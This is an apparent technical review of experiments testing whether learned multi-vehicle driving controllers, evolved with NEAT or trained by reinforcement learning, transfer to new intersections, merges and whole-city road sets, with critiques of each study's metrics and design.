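Cherry combined three algorithms, three difficulty levels and three amounts of exposure, meaning the number of intersections used in training. One algorithm was NEAT. Conventional neuroevolution changes only the weights of a network whose structure the designer has chosen, here with thirty hidden nodes. HyperNEAT evolves a separate network that calculates the weights of the driving network from the positions of its nodes. The training intersections depended on the difficulty:

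| Difficulty | With one intersection | Second added | Third added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | circle | on-ramp | crossing |
| Medium | four-way | circle | on-ramp with T-junction |
| Hard | four-way, three lanes | four-way, two lanes | small circle |

Each candidate controller drove fifteen trials per generation, regardless of how many intersections the trials covered. Cherry ran each training regime ten times and tested the best controller from those ten runs on three new layouts. Two were complex intersections, and the third was a straight road with many pedestrians crossing it. Each tested controller drove 1,000 trials on each layout at each of three traffic levels, for a total of 9,000.

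About half of the 27 controllers did no better on the new layouts than the baseline, which does not react to anything. The best was trained with NEAT on three easy intersections. Cherry gives its median score as 0.75 in the results chapter and 0.795 in the discussion. Either score means about eight collisions for every ten the baseline has.

This controller had no collisions in some trials but eight in another, which is far from safe. It drove at full speed most of the time, braked fully about 9% of the time, and steered left and right almost equally. HyperNEAT with three hard intersections produced the worst controller. It steered hard left about 90% of the time, which did not help prevent collisions.

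Scores in training had been better. The easy regimes levelled off at about half the baseline's collisions, with most of the improvement in the first twenty generations. The rise from 0.5 in training to 0.75 or more in the tests is not due to layout alone, because these controllers trained in light traffic and the tests used all three traffic levels.

### What exposure explains

The best and worst controllers had both trained on three intersections, so the number of training intersections alone doesn't determine how well a controller transfers. Cherry's medians for the easy regimes show the same thing at a constant difficulty. The last column converts these medians to collisions per ten baseline collisions.

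| Algorithm | Training intersections | Median score | Approximate collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | 1 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| NEAT | 2 | 1.0 | 10 |
| NEAT | 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| HyperNEAT | 1 | 1.2 | 12 |
| HyperNEAT | 2 | 1.0 | 10 |
| HyperNEAT | 3 | 1.2 | 12 |

With NEAT, each intersection added to training reduced collisions by about a fifth or more. With HyperNEAT, adding a second intersection helped, but adding a third undid the improvement. Across all 27 controllers, those trained on two intersections did best on average.

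Cherry's discussion lists exposure among the factors with little impact on performance, but the conclusion describes higher exposure as a great benefit. The evidence weakly favours more exposure. Only three of the fifteen best controllers had trained on a single intersection, when five would be expected if exposure made no difference. In that case, three or fewer would still occur by chance about one time in nine.

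The results may be unclear partly because the number of intersections is a poor measure of their variety. The easy set contains a circle, an on-ramp and a crossing, where vehicles meet in different ways. Two of the three hard intersections are four-way junctions that differ only in the number of lanes. Training on the hard set therefore involves heavier traffic but less variety than the number of intersections implies. Because the difficulty factor combines traffic and layout, either could explain Cherry's finding that harder training produced worse controllers.

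Another problem is that Cherry tested only one controller from each regime. Most of the differences were statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 9,000 trials per controller. But because results also vary between runs of the same regime, a significant difference between two networks doesn't show that the better one's regime would produce a better network again. Each controller was the best of ten runs in training, but Cherry found no correlation between performance in training and performance in the tests, so the choice was close to random as far as transfer is concerned. Testing all ten controllers from every regime, 270 in total, would have shown whether the regimes differ by more than their own runs do. With 30 trials of each combination, this would have taken fewer than the 243,000 trials that Cherry ran on the 27 controllers.

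The thesis is also relevant to the suspicion that Huang and Nitschke's hybrid networks transferred badly because they were too simple. Cherry measured complexity as the number of nodes plus the number of connections. A NEAT network here starts at 44, with every sensor connected to both outputs and no hidden nodes. The best controller had a complexity of 45, having added only a weak connection between the outputs. The most complex NEAT network, at 54, was among the worst performers, and the conventional networks, at 526, had no advantage either. So hidden nodes were not necessary for the best transfer in this experiment. The cars had less to do, though, because the simulator kept them on their paths. A network that mainly has to slow down when something is near can manage with a weighted sum of its sensor readings, but a vehicle that must find its own way round an obstacle may need a more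 complex network.

Cherry, like Huang, did not evolve any controllers on the test layouts, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.75 is close to the limit for these sensors.

### Changing the road instead

Flanagan, Heathcock and Williams present three student projects at Cape Town, also supervised by Nitschke, on one poster, *Autonomous Vehicles on the Roads of the Future*. They ask whether roads need to change to suit automated vehicles or whether the vehicles' controllers should cope without such help, and the projects address both sides of this question.

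One project used NEAT to evolve controllers for shared-space intersections, which largely remove the separation between kinds of road user. The controllers usually matched or beat a hand-written one and generalised well to intersections they had not encountered. This result is more favourable than Cherry's, but the controllers also behaved strangely, and their performance varied more than the students considered ideal. High variance is a serious fault in a vehicle controller, because a good average may include a few very bad crossings among many smooth ones.

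Another project, described in a poster, compared objective, novelty and hybrid search on standard intersections. No method was clearly best on average, but hybrid search gave the most consistent results. Hybrid search had come last on new tracks in Huang's experiment. The two results need not conflict, because the poster reports no separate test of its controllers on new intersections.

In the last project, the students evolved the intersection along with the controller, a method called coevolution, which keeps combinations of the two that work well together. They tried it with NEAT and with CoSyNE, another neuroevolution algorithm, and compared the results with what they call generalised NEAT, a controller evolved without a changing intersection. The coevolved pairs did better, and the difference was very large at a four-way intersection but much smaller at an eight-way one.

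An advantage for coevolution is what one would expect, because it can choose its own test. If c₀ is the standard intersection, π_g the general controller, c* the evolved intersection and π* its partner, and if a higher score is better, the advantage divides into two parts:

J(π*, c*) − J(π_g, c₀) = ( J(π*, c*) − J(π_c₀, c₀) ) + L(π_g, c₀)

The term in brackets is the gain from a better road when each road has a controller made for it. L is the general controller's transfer loss, which better training could reduce without changing the road. The comparison on the poster gives only the sum of the two. L would be close to zero if the general controller had evolved on the same fixed four-way intersection, and nearly all of the advantage would then come from the road. If it had evolved on other intersections, transfer loss could account for a good part of the advantage. Testing a controller evolved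 for the standard intersection on that intersection would separate the two terms.

The smaller advantage at eight arms may be due to the number of routes. Without U-turns, an intersection with four arms has 12 routes through it, and one with eight has 56. There may be less room to arrange so many routes without conflict, or the search may need longer to find a good arrangement. Either would limit coevolution at the intersections where coordination is hardest.

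Whether to adapt the policy or the road depends on where the vehicles will drive. A port or warehouse can build a few intersections around one controller because its vehicles never need to leave. A city vehicle has to use thousands of existing intersections, and rebuilding them would cost far more than retraining the controller. Coevolution also mostly postpones the transfer problem, because a controller evolved with one intersection still has to transfer to the next unless they share the same design. Roads also last longer than software, so an intersection designed around one controller may be poorly suited to its replacement.

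One could leave the roads unchanged and give each intersection its own controller, which a vehicle loads on arrival. No single policy would have to handle every layout, but someone would have to train and check a controller for each intersection, and vehicles running different versions could meet in the same intersection.

### Hiding the layout from the network

Since 2023, very little evolutionary research on groups of vehicles has tested one controller on unseen layouts. The closest work avoids much of the problem by giving the neural network inputs that barely depend on the layout. Jacquelin, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Neuroevolution Application to Collaborative and Heuristics-Based Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Cohort Simulation*, evolved speed controllers for intersections without signals. Each agent is a cohort, a group of vehicles travelling together.

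A hand-written rule sets the cohorts' order of priority. The first cohort to come within 200 m of the intersection may stay at the speed limit. The second must adjust its speed to avoid the first, and the third must avoid whichever of the two its route conflicts with. When one cohort clears the intersection, the others move up in priority.

The evolved network only has to carry out this order. When a cohort must give way to one other, the network's inputs are each cohort's speed, length and distance to the point where the lanes cross. It receives no information about the number of arms, the angle of the crossing or the shape of the approach. During training, Jacquelin and colleagues varied the initial speeds from 10 to 25 m/s, the lengths from 15 to 100 m and the distances from 50 to 500 m. A new intersection where these values stay within the same ranges produces inputs like those in training,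 and the same controller can be copied to each crossing point. The team simulated a simple intersection and then one with added turning lanes.

This removes some of the difficulty, but the rest still has to be handled elsewhere. Every cohort needs to know the speed, length and position of others that may be out of sight, which requires communication, and something has to identify the crossing points on each new road. People wrote the priority rule that decides who yields, which is the hard part of coordination. Cherry's networks had to manage all of this with range readings alone, and a nearby car on a roundabout can produce the same readings as one on a crossing road but require a different response.

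Adding turning lanes to one intersection is also a modest change of layout. A harder test would put crossing points so close together that slowing down for one blocks another, or would use a merge, where two cohorts must share a lane afterwards rather than just take turns at a point. In those layouts, the controller needs more information than the distance to a single crossing.

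## Reinforcement-learned policies moved to a few new layouts

Intersections and highway merges both require a driver to judge a gap and take it or wait, so a policy trained on one might be of some use on the other. Several reinforcement learning experiments have tested this kind of transfer, with results ranging from complete failure to apparent success. Much of the difference comes from how much of the driving the policy had to learn.

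### From an intersection to a highway merge

In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*, Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026) trained a car to cross an intersection without traffic signals, then had it merge onto a highway from an on-ramp, with no further training. They compared three controllers.

The end-to-end policy is a network that outputs steering and acceleration directly. It was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

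Plain model predictive control involves no learning. It uses a mathematical model of the car to plan the next sixteen time steps, carries out only the first step of the plan, and plans again a tenth of a second later. The best plan is the one with the lowest cost,

J = Σₖ ( ‖e⊥‖² + ‖e∥‖² + ‖e_θv‖² + ‖u‖² + ‖Δu‖² ) + final error

where e⊥ and e∥ are the car's distances from a reference path, sideways and lengthwise, e_θv is the error in heading and speed, u is the steering and acceleration command, and Δu is the change in that command from one step to the next. Each term has its own weight. A separate rule handles other traffic. It assumes that every other vehicle will keep its present speed and direction, and if a collision is due within a set time, it replaces the target speed with a steady slowdown to zero.

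The combined controller adds a network, also trained with PPO, that sets the target speed ten times a second. Predictive control still does all the steering, and the braking rule still overrides the target speed when a collision is near.

Rahmani and colleagues ran each controller for 1,000 episodes at each of three traffic levels. At the hardest level, the results in per cent were:

| Controller | Success at intersection | Success at merge | Collisions at merge | Off the road at merge |
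|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 67.3 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Plain predictive control | 62.8 | 87.8 | 12.2 | 0 |
| End-to-end policy | 53.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

At the two easier levels of the merge, with one or two other vehicles, both predictive controllers succeeded every time, while the end-to-end policy always left the road.

This is a failure to follow the road. The car left the road within the first few simulation steps and never hit another vehicle. In training, the policy lost 10 points for leaving the road and 50 for crashing, so swerving off the road to avoid a crash may sometimes have been the better choice at the intersection. That can hardly explain the failure at the merge, where the car left the road so early and only one other vehicle was present.

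The inputs suggest a better explanation. The network in the combined controller receives every vehicle's position in global coordinates and a few summary values, such as the distance to the nearest predicted conflict, but nothing about the edges of the road. If the end-to-end policy had similar inputs, it could learn to start turning at a particular pair of coordinates on the training map. On the merge, the road around those coordinates would be quite different. The predictive controllers avoid this problem because they follow a reference path that changes with the road.

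The high success rates at the merge therefore come mostly from the part of the controller that involved no learning. At the hardest level, compared with plain predictive control, letting the network choose the speed raised the success rate by 4.5 percentage points at the intersection but lowered it by 4.5 points at the merge. Both differences were statistically significant. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the network had learned speed changes suited to traffic from several directions, which interfered with finding a gap in a single stream.

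The generalisation gap would not have shown this. The combined controller succeeded more often at the merge than at the intersection where it was trained, a gap of minus 16 points. But the hardest merge had four other vehicles, while the hardest intersection started with ten and kept adding more. Plain predictive control, which had no training to transfer, improved by 25 points from the intersection to the merge. There was no version of the combined controller trained on the merge for comparison. One could presumably have learned to request the fixed speed that plain predictive control uses, so the transfer loss is probably at least 4.5 points.

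Although the title refers to multi-agent scenarios, only one car learns. The simulator drives the others, and at the intersection they do not try to avoid collisions. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how a single car follows the road, but weak evidence about cooperation.

### Four vehicles trained on one intersection

*SigmaRL* (Xu, Hu and Alrifaee, 2024) trained four vehicles together, which makes it a better test of cooperation. The vehicles are simulated model cars, 16 cm long with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, on a map copied from a laboratory testbed. They all run the same policy, which sets steering angle and speed. Training used a centralised critic and took about a million samples and less than an hour on an ordinary processor.

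Xu and colleagues studied how the choice of inputs affects transfer. Their policy receives 32 numbers. Ten describe the car and its lane: its speed, its distances to the left boundary, the right boundary and the centre line, and the coordinates of three points on the centre line ahead. The other 22 give the coordinates of the four corners, the velocity and the distance of each of two surrounding cars.

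All coordinates are relative to the car, so a left-hand bend produces much the same inputs anywhere on the map, which would not be true with global coordinates. The inputs also don't describe the junction as a whole, so they represent a roundabout as a curved lane with other cars nearby.

The vehicles trained only on the intersection in the middle of the testbed map. Xu and colleagues then tested the policy on four layouts: the whole map, a different intersection, an on-ramp and a roundabout. The whole map is only partly new, since it contains the training intersection. Each test consisted of 32 one-minute simulations of 1,200 time steps. The collision rate is the percentage of time steps in which vehicles cause a collision:

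| Test layout | Cars | Collisions between cars (%) | Collisions with lane boundary (%) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map | 15 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| New intersection | 6 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| On-ramp | 8 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Roundabout | 8 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that collision rates stayed below 1% while the cars drove at more than 80% of top speed. This is a real achievement for cars that learned on a single intersection, and far better than the end-to-end policy did at the highway merge. But the rates are percentages of time steps, which makes collisions seem rarer than they are. The simulator moves a car to a new position as soon as it collides, so each time step with a collision is roughly one separate accident. On the new intersection, the 0.96% rate means eleven to twelve accidents a minute among six cars, or about one for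 every 140 car lengths driven. The roundabout had about four a minute and the on-ramp about one.

Removing crashed cars from the scene also makes the test easier in one respect, because a collision never blocks the road for the others.

The table separates the two kinds of failure unusually well. Nine out of ten collisions on the new intersection were with a lane boundary, which points to a failure of road-following, while nearly four out of five on the roundabout were between cars, which points to a failure of coordination. This division is only approximate because there were no runs with a single car. The same policy seems to have had different weaknesses on different roads, which an average over the layouts would have hidden.

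### Which inputs made the difference

To find out which of their choices mattered, Xu and colleagues trained five more policies, each with one feature of the input design changed. The table gives the rate of collisions between cars, again as a percentage of time steps:

| Inputs | Whole map | New intersection | On-ramp | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
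| Position, angle and size of other cars instead of corners | 0.56 | 1.33 | 0.55 | 2.10 |
| No distance to other cars | 0.92 | 2.42 | 3.56 | 4.78 |
| Points along lane boundaries instead of distances to them | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| No distance to centre line | 0.62 | 1.76 | 2.56 | 3.59 |

The remaining policy used a bird's-eye view instead of coordinates relative to the car. On the three hand-drawn layouts its vehicles barely moved, at 0.06 to 0.07 m/s, and on the whole map they collided in 26% of time steps. This policy had also learned the least during training, so its poor results are partly a failure to learn, not only a failure to transfer.

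Among the policies that kept moving, removing the distance to other cars reduced performance the most. This is surprising because the network still receives the corners of each neighbouring car and could in principle calculate the distance from them. It could likewise calculate the distance to the centre line from the points ahead. Evidently, a small network trained on a million samples does not learn these calculations well enough, so it helps to do them in advance.

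It is less clear whether this helps with transfer in particular. Without the distance to other cars as an input, collisions between cars were 23 times as frequent on the partly familiar whole map and 18 times as frequent on the roundabout. Because these factors are similar, the input may improve driving in general rather than transfer specifically.

The policy that received points along the lane boundaries, rather than distances to them, did almost as well as the full design on the whole map (0.05% against 0.04%), but had about five to nine times as many collisions between cars on the three other layouts. One would expect this if the network had learned to use the points in a way that depends on the training map. Xu and colleagues credit distances with reducing collisions with the boundaries themselves, but on the new intersection those collisions were more frequent with distances (0.86%)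 than with points (0.47%).

Each of these comparisons is between single trained networks, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training, as with Cherry's intersection controllers. Large effects that occur on every layout, such as the effect of the distance to other cars, are the most likely to appear again if the experiments were repeated.

Xu and colleagues also combined collision rate, deviation from the centre line and speed into a composite score:

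score = − (collision rate / average) − (deviation / average) + (speed / average)

Each average is over the six policies on the same layout, so changing one policy alters the scores of all the others, and scores from different layouts are not comparable. This makes the score hard to use for measuring transfer. On the whole map, the bird's-eye policy collided so often that it raised the average collision rate to nearly 5%, so differences in collision rate among the other policies barely affected their scores. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the score also favours caution. Cars that never move get zero, which is better than the full design's −0.30 on the new intersection.

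Two simple additions would make the experiment more informative. A separate score on the training intersection, with four cars as in training, would give the generalisation gap. Training policies specifically for each new layout would show whether twelve accidents a minute is a failure of transfer or about the best that these inputs and this amount of training can achieve there. Each policy takes under an hour to train, so ten runs on each of the three hand-drawn layouts would take little more than a day on one computer.

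The inputs also require each car to have a detailed map of the lanes, its exact position on that map and a route to follow, and to receive the positions of other cars' corners by radio. The cars could not use the policy on a new road until someone had made such a map.

### Stop or go at five unseen intersections

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) got the most positive result on real road layouts, reported in *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles*. They simulated intersections without signals, where some vehicles have human-like drivers and the rest are robot vehicles that share one learned policy. They trained the policy on four intersections in Colorado Springs, with traffic reconstructed from the city's counts, and tested it on five others: a four-way and a three-way intersection from the city's data, and three invented ones with three, four and seven incoming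 lanes on each side.

Wang and colleagues compared the average waiting time with that under traffic lights at the same intersection. They varied the percentage of robot vehicles in the traffic rather than having a fixed number of vehicles learn.

At the unseen four-way intersection, the policy matched the traffic lights once about 60% of vehicles were robots, and did better above that. At the unseen three-way intersection, it needed only 40% to match them, and with 90% it cut waiting by about 62.5%. At the invented intersections, it began to outperform the lights at around 70%. These results are similar to those from training, where the policy outperformed the lights at all four intersections once robots made up 70% of the traffic.

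Comparing a policy with traffic lights on the test road is a sensible way to allow for differences in difficulty, and it is more informative than a raw drop in score. It does not measure the transfer loss, because a learned policy could do better than the lights, and the result also depends on how well the lights are timed. The three invented intersections are also well matched. If their traffic figures are per lane, as the units suggest, each carries about 6,600 vehicles an hour in total, so the number of lanes changes while total traffic stays almost the same.

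Several features of the set-up made transfer easier. Most importantly, the policy chooses only between Stop and Go, within 30 m of the intersection. The simulator handles steering, precise speed and emergency braking when a collision is near. This makes impossible the kind of road-following failure that ended every run of the end-to-end policy at the merge.

The inputs also omit most of the layout. Wang and colleagues divide traffic into eight streams, one going straight and one turning left from each of four directions. They leave out right turns, which cause few conflicts. For each stream, the network receives the queue length, the average wait, and ten binary values showing which parts of the stream's path through the intersection are occupied. With the vehicle's own distance to the intersection, the input is 97 numbers, whether there are ten incoming lanes or 28. Jacquelin and colleagues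 used the same idea for their cohorts of vehicles.

The three-way intersection fits this scheme, with the inputs for its missing streams set to zero. It was new to the policy but also simpler. Under Wang and colleagues' rules for which streams can cross safely, 20 pairs of streams may conflict at a full four-way intersection, compared with four pairs among the four streams of the three-way one. This may be why waiting with 90% robots fell more there than at any of the training intersections, where the reduction ranged from about 11% to 53%.

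A hand-written rule then checks the network's choices. A vehicle that chooses Go may enter only if no vehicle is on a conflicting path. If several vehicles with conflicting paths choose Go at once, the rule admits the one with the highest priority, which depends on waiting time and queue length. Much of the coordination comes from this rule. When Wang and colleagues removed it, none of the three learning algorithms they tried reduced waiting times.

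That comparison removes the rule and keeps the learning. Testing the rule without the learning would be just as useful for judging transfer. If every robot vehicle always chose Go, the rule would still let vehicles through one conflict at a time, with priority to long queues and long waits. Running that version at the five unseen intersections would show how much the learned policy adds there. In the highway merge experiment, a similar comparison with plain predictive control showed that the learned part had become a handicap.

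Some evidence suggests that the network learns part of the coordination itself. During training, the share of its decisions that conflicted with another vehicle's fell to about 6% when 60% of vehicles were robots, and to under 3% when all of them were. These figures come from the training intersections, though, and the conflict rate on the unseen ones would test transfer more directly than waiting time does.

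Another weakness of waiting time as a score is that it counts only vehicles standing within the 30 m zone. At the 5 m per vehicle that Wang and colleagues assume, about six cars per lane fit in that zone, so cars further back in a long queue add nothing to the average. The score also does not measure safety, which the set-up leaves to the simulator's braking.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their eight-stream scheme works only for intersections with up to four arms, and that larger intersections and roundabouts would need a new one. The positive result therefore applies only to variation within a family of roads that the designers had already described in the inputs. That could still be very useful for a city where most intersections have four arms or fewer.

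### Tests that keep the road the same

Some experiments described as tests of generalisation change the traffic or the starting positions but not the road. In *CM3*, Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues (2018) trained two cars to change lanes cooperatively on a straight, four-lane road 200 m long. Their method, also called CM3, first trains one car alone and then adds the second. In the usual arrangement, the cars start in neighbouring lanes and must swap lanes.

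The two cars trained on an otherwise empty road. To test generalisation, Yang and colleagues added heavy simulator-controlled traffic and tried several combinations of starting and target lanes. Each car can earn at most 10 points for reaching the centre of its target lane, so the pair can score at most 20. CM3 scored between 14.9 and 16.4, almost the same as in training. One combination, which was rare in training, required cars starting in the two lanes on one side to reach the two on the other. CM3 scored 16.35 on it, and two older algorithms scored 9.73 and 8.1.

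This suggests that cars can learn to cooperate in pairs and keep doing so in denser traffic, at least if the other vehicles react to them very little. But the cars were tested on the same 200 m of straight road, so the result doesn't show what either car would do at a bend.

The same is true of *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), which studies altruistic driving. Automated cars drive on a highway while another vehicle tries to merge from a ramp. Each car's reward combines its own progress with that of other automated cars and human drivers, and adds a bonus when the merge succeeds. With the right balance between these terms, some cars slow down to hold back the traffic behind them and others speed up to open a gap.

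Toghi and colleagues trained these cars for 15,000 episodes and tested them over 3,000 more with starting conditions from a range four times as wide. Their preferred network crashed in 3.3% of episodes with the original range and 4.8% with the widest. The crash rate of an alternative network design, from their companion paper *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), rose from 6.2% to 78.9%. The rate for another alternative, first designed for video games, rose from 9.6% to 41.2% with a medium range but fell to 12.9% with the widest, a pattern that a steady increase in difficulty would not produce.

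A policy can go from rarely crashing to crashing in most episodes when only the starting conditions change. If a new layout also places vehicles at unfamiliar distances and speeds, that alone may explain a large drop in score. Experimenters can check this by widening the range of starting conditions on the training road before testing the new layout.

The companion paper also uses a highway merge as its base scenario. Toghi and colleagues state that they trained and tested their cars in the same scenario and did not try them in others. They expected the cars to learn the same altruism for driving in general, given enough training data. Part of the design would need to change first, because the bonus in the reward depends on the scenario and the network's inputs mark which vehicle is trying to merge.

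### Physical roads and physical vehicles

Tests with real vehicles also usually keep the same layout, because they are meant to test whether a policy trained in simulation still works on real cars, which respond late and imprecisely and have noisy sensors. Success at this kind of transfer is not evidence that a policy can handle a new road.

*Simulation to Scaled City* (Jang, Chalaki and colleagues, 2019) trained two automated vehicles in simulation to lead groups of vehicles onto a roundabout, then ran the policies on a 1:25 scale model city at the University of Delaware without further training. The simulated roundabout copied the one in the model city, so the policies moved from software to hardware but kept the same layout. A policy trained without noise caused severe slowdowns on the model. A second policy, trained with random noise in its observations and actions, regulated the flow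 consistently and reduced the average travel time by 5% and the longest by 22%.

Candela, Parada and colleagues (2022) made a similar move with several vehicles at once, in *Transferring Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Autonomous Driving using Sim-to-Real*. They used Duckietown, a platform of small robot cars on a model road, and trained in a simulator built to imitate it. Their method was domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulator's properties during training so that the policy does not depend on any one setting. They report that it reduced the difference between simulated and real performance by 90%. Again, they measured the effect of moving to hardware.

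The largest trial took place in November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville, with 100 vehicles in ordinary traffic. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes the learned controllers, which were meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which one driver's braking spreads backwards through the traffic. The controllers adjusted only speed, while human drivers steered. They were trained in a simulation based on recorded drives along the same highway. The trial is important evidence that learned controllers can run on many real cars at once, but it did not test whether they transfer to a new road layout.

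A physical test of layout transfer could be smaller than that. Duckietown's roads are built from floor tiles that can be rearranged, so researchers could train a policy for one layout, run it there with real cars, then rearrange the tiles and run it again. Any drop in performance on the first run would come from moving to hardware, and any further drop on the second would come from the new layout.

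## Tests over hundreds or thousands of roads

The experiments so far tested policies on at most a handful of new layouts, so one unusual road could change the result. With hundreds of roads, researchers can also measure how transfer depends on the number of training roads, and see whether a poor average comes from poor results on a few roads or on most of them.

### Score against the number of training roads

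To measure that dependence, a researcher picks N training roads at random, trains a policy on them, and scores it on both those roads and a fixed, separate set of test roads. Repeating this for N = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 gives a curve of average training scores and a curve of average test scores. The difference between the two curves at any N is the generalisation gap.

When N is small, a policy can score well in training by learning the particular bends and junctions it trains on, but it then scores poorly on the test roads. As N grows, this works less well, and the training score usually falls while the test score rises. If the curves meet at a high score, the policy mainly lacked variety in training. If they meet at a low score, the policy drives badly on both sets of roads, and more training roads will not help because the sensors, the network or the learning algorithm is limiting performance.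 If both curves level off with a gap between them, the test roads probably differ in kind from the training roads.

The amount of training affects the curves too. If the total is fixed at a million time steps, each of a thousand roads gets only a thousand steps, and the training score may fall for lack of practice. The points for few training roads also need many repeats, because a policy trained on one road depends heavily on which road it was. Cherry's comparison of one, two and three training intersections covers only the start of such a curve, with one controller tested at each point.

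### Roads assembled from blocks

Li, Peng and colleagues obtained enough roads for a full curve by procedural generation, in which a program builds maps from random choices. Their simulator, PGDrive, presented in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (2020), has a set of road blocks, including straights, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts and junctions, with adjustable properties such as length and curvature. The program picks a block, chooses its properties and attaches it to a free end of the map. If the block overlaps existing road, the program tries again.

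Cars trained on a few of these maps did well on them and much worse on new ones. Success on new maps rose with the number of training maps, which was early evidence that training on more varied roads improves transfer. But only one car was learning at a time, and the simulator controlled the rest of the traffic.

MetaDrive, the successor to PGDrive, added environments in which many vehicles learn together. Five have fixed layouts: a roundabout, an intersection, a tollgate, a bottleneck and a parking lot. A sixth can generate its map, so researchers can train and test vehicles on different roads.

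### Sixteen thousand real intersections

Generated maps also don't reflect how often each kind of road occurs in a real city. *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of cooperative driving tasks built from 16,334 real intersections with traffic lights in ten US cities. The tasks involve eco-driving, in which vehicles adjust their speed near the lights to reduce the traffic's total carbon dioxide emissions. A learned policy controls some of the vehicles, and the others behave like human drivers.

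The lane lengths, lane counts, turn lanes and speed limits come from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and the traffic volumes come from official daily counts. The simulator includes the neighbouring intersections because their lights affect when vehicles arrive. Human-like vehicles use a standard car-following formula, which the team fitted to drone recordings of real traffic. Varying the season, the time of day, the type of engine and the share of controlled vehicles gives about a million scenarios.

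Each city has its own distribution of roads, and the number of intersections ranges from 282 in Salt Lake City to 4,276 in Los Angeles. Researchers can therefore test a policy on other intersections in the same city or in a different city.

The policy sets only acceleration, while hand-written rules control lane changes and prevent collisions. The policy's inputs include the state of the traffic lights, the time until they change, and the speed and distance of nearby vehicles. Unlike the three-vehicle team on the wide road, it also receives part of the context c directly, including the number of lanes, their length and the speed limit.

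A single setting, η, determines how far the vehicles share their reward:

rᵢ = η · (1/n) Σⱼ uⱼ + (1 − η) · uᵢ

Here n is the number of vehicles, and uⱼ is vehicle j's speed minus penalties for standing still and for emitting carbon dioxide. Each vehicle receives only its own score when η = 0, and the average over all vehicles, including human-driven ones, when η = 1. Sharing makes learning harder because in a fleet of fifty, a vehicle's own score makes up a fiftieth of a fully shared reward. The account of the experiments does not give η, so it is unclear how cooperative the tested objective was.

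### How the standard algorithms did

Jayawardana and colleagues tested four algorithms. One was PPO, and another was DDPG, a method for continuous commands such as acceleration. The other two were designed for groups of agents. MAPPO adds a centralised critic to PPO, and GCRL uses a graph network to model cooperation between agents. The team trained and tested each algorithm within Salt Lake City and again within Atlanta, with the policy controlling a third of the vehicles.

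All four methods failed on many approaches (the roads leading into an intersection), either by raising emissions above those of human-like driving or by letting fewer vehicles through. DDPG failed least often. The team dropped MAPPO and GCRL, which did worse than the two general methods, from the remaining tests.

The policies seem to have failed more at learning the task than at transferring it. It is unclear from the account whether the test intersections within a city were also used for training. If they were, the policies could not drive well even on familiar roads. The policies also had little opportunity to memorise individual intersections, because each run had only 5,000 episodes, or about 18 per intersection in Salt Lake City and 8 in Atlanta if training covered the intersections evenly.

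The next test, on generated intersections, measured whether PPO and DDPG could handle new combinations of familiar features. Training covered wide ranges, such as lane lengths from 100 to 775 m and inflows from 100 to 600 vehicles an hour, but left out certain combinations. The test used only the omitted combinations, such as lanes of 325 to 500 m with inflows of 400 to 500 vehicles an hour. Human-like driving did better than both algorithms in almost every case.

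That result is weaker evidence about recombination than it seems. A combination was left out of training only if all seven features fell within narrow ranges. If training drew each feature evenly from its range, about one combination in 7,400 would meet that condition, so a run of 5,000 episodes would probably have included none or one of them even without the exclusion. The exclusion therefore hardly changed the training, and the policies would presumably have done just as badly on similar intersections that training did include.

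The last test moved the policies trained in Salt Lake City to Atlanta without further training, and they did poorly there as well. The team had also trained policies in Atlanta, so comparing the two sets there would give a transfer loss for a whole city instead of a single road. But the results are shown as histograms without averages. The policies trained in Atlanta also did poorly, so a small loss would mean only that the policies from Salt Lake City were about as bad.

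The scoring rule sets a policy's emission benefit at an intersection to zero if the policy lets fewer vehicles through than human-like driving does, however much it changed emissions. The tall bars at 0% in the histograms therefore combine policies that made no difference to emissions with policies that held up traffic.

The team trained four policies for each algorithm and reported the best, which makes the widespread failure more convincing. But they used the default settings of a standard software library, so the experiment shows only that these algorithms don't work here without adaptation. Careful tuning might do considerably better.

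### One policy for everything or many specialists

The same research group got much better results with an adapted version of PPO in *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale*. Jayawardana and colleagues studied about 6,000 intersections in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco. They divided the problem into smaller ones instead of training one policy for all the intersections.

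They split each intersection into pairs of roads, one leading in and one leading out. Traffic lights already separate the streams that would otherwise conflict, so the simulator can handle each pair on its own. The team then sorted the pairs into 28 groups by number of lanes, number of signal phases and share of controlled vehicles. They trained 56 policies, two for each group, one with a heavy penalty for standing still and one with a lighter penalty.

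The training roads were synthetic. Their features were spread evenly across the range found in the real cities, so that common types of intersection would not dominate training. The real intersections were used for testing.

For each real scenario, the team simulated fourteen candidate policies trained for that scenario's share of controlled vehicles. From those that did not reduce traffic flow or cause queues at neighbouring intersections, they chose the one with the lowest emissions. If no candidate qualified, the controlled vehicles kept driving like humans.

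Jayawardana and colleagues call this zero-shot transfer, and no policy's weights change. But choosing a policy requires simulating the test intersection, which an ordinary zero-shot test does not allow. The result therefore measures the whole procedure of training, simulating and choosing, not how well any one policy transfers. A city could reasonably run these simulations before deployment, since its intersections rarely change.

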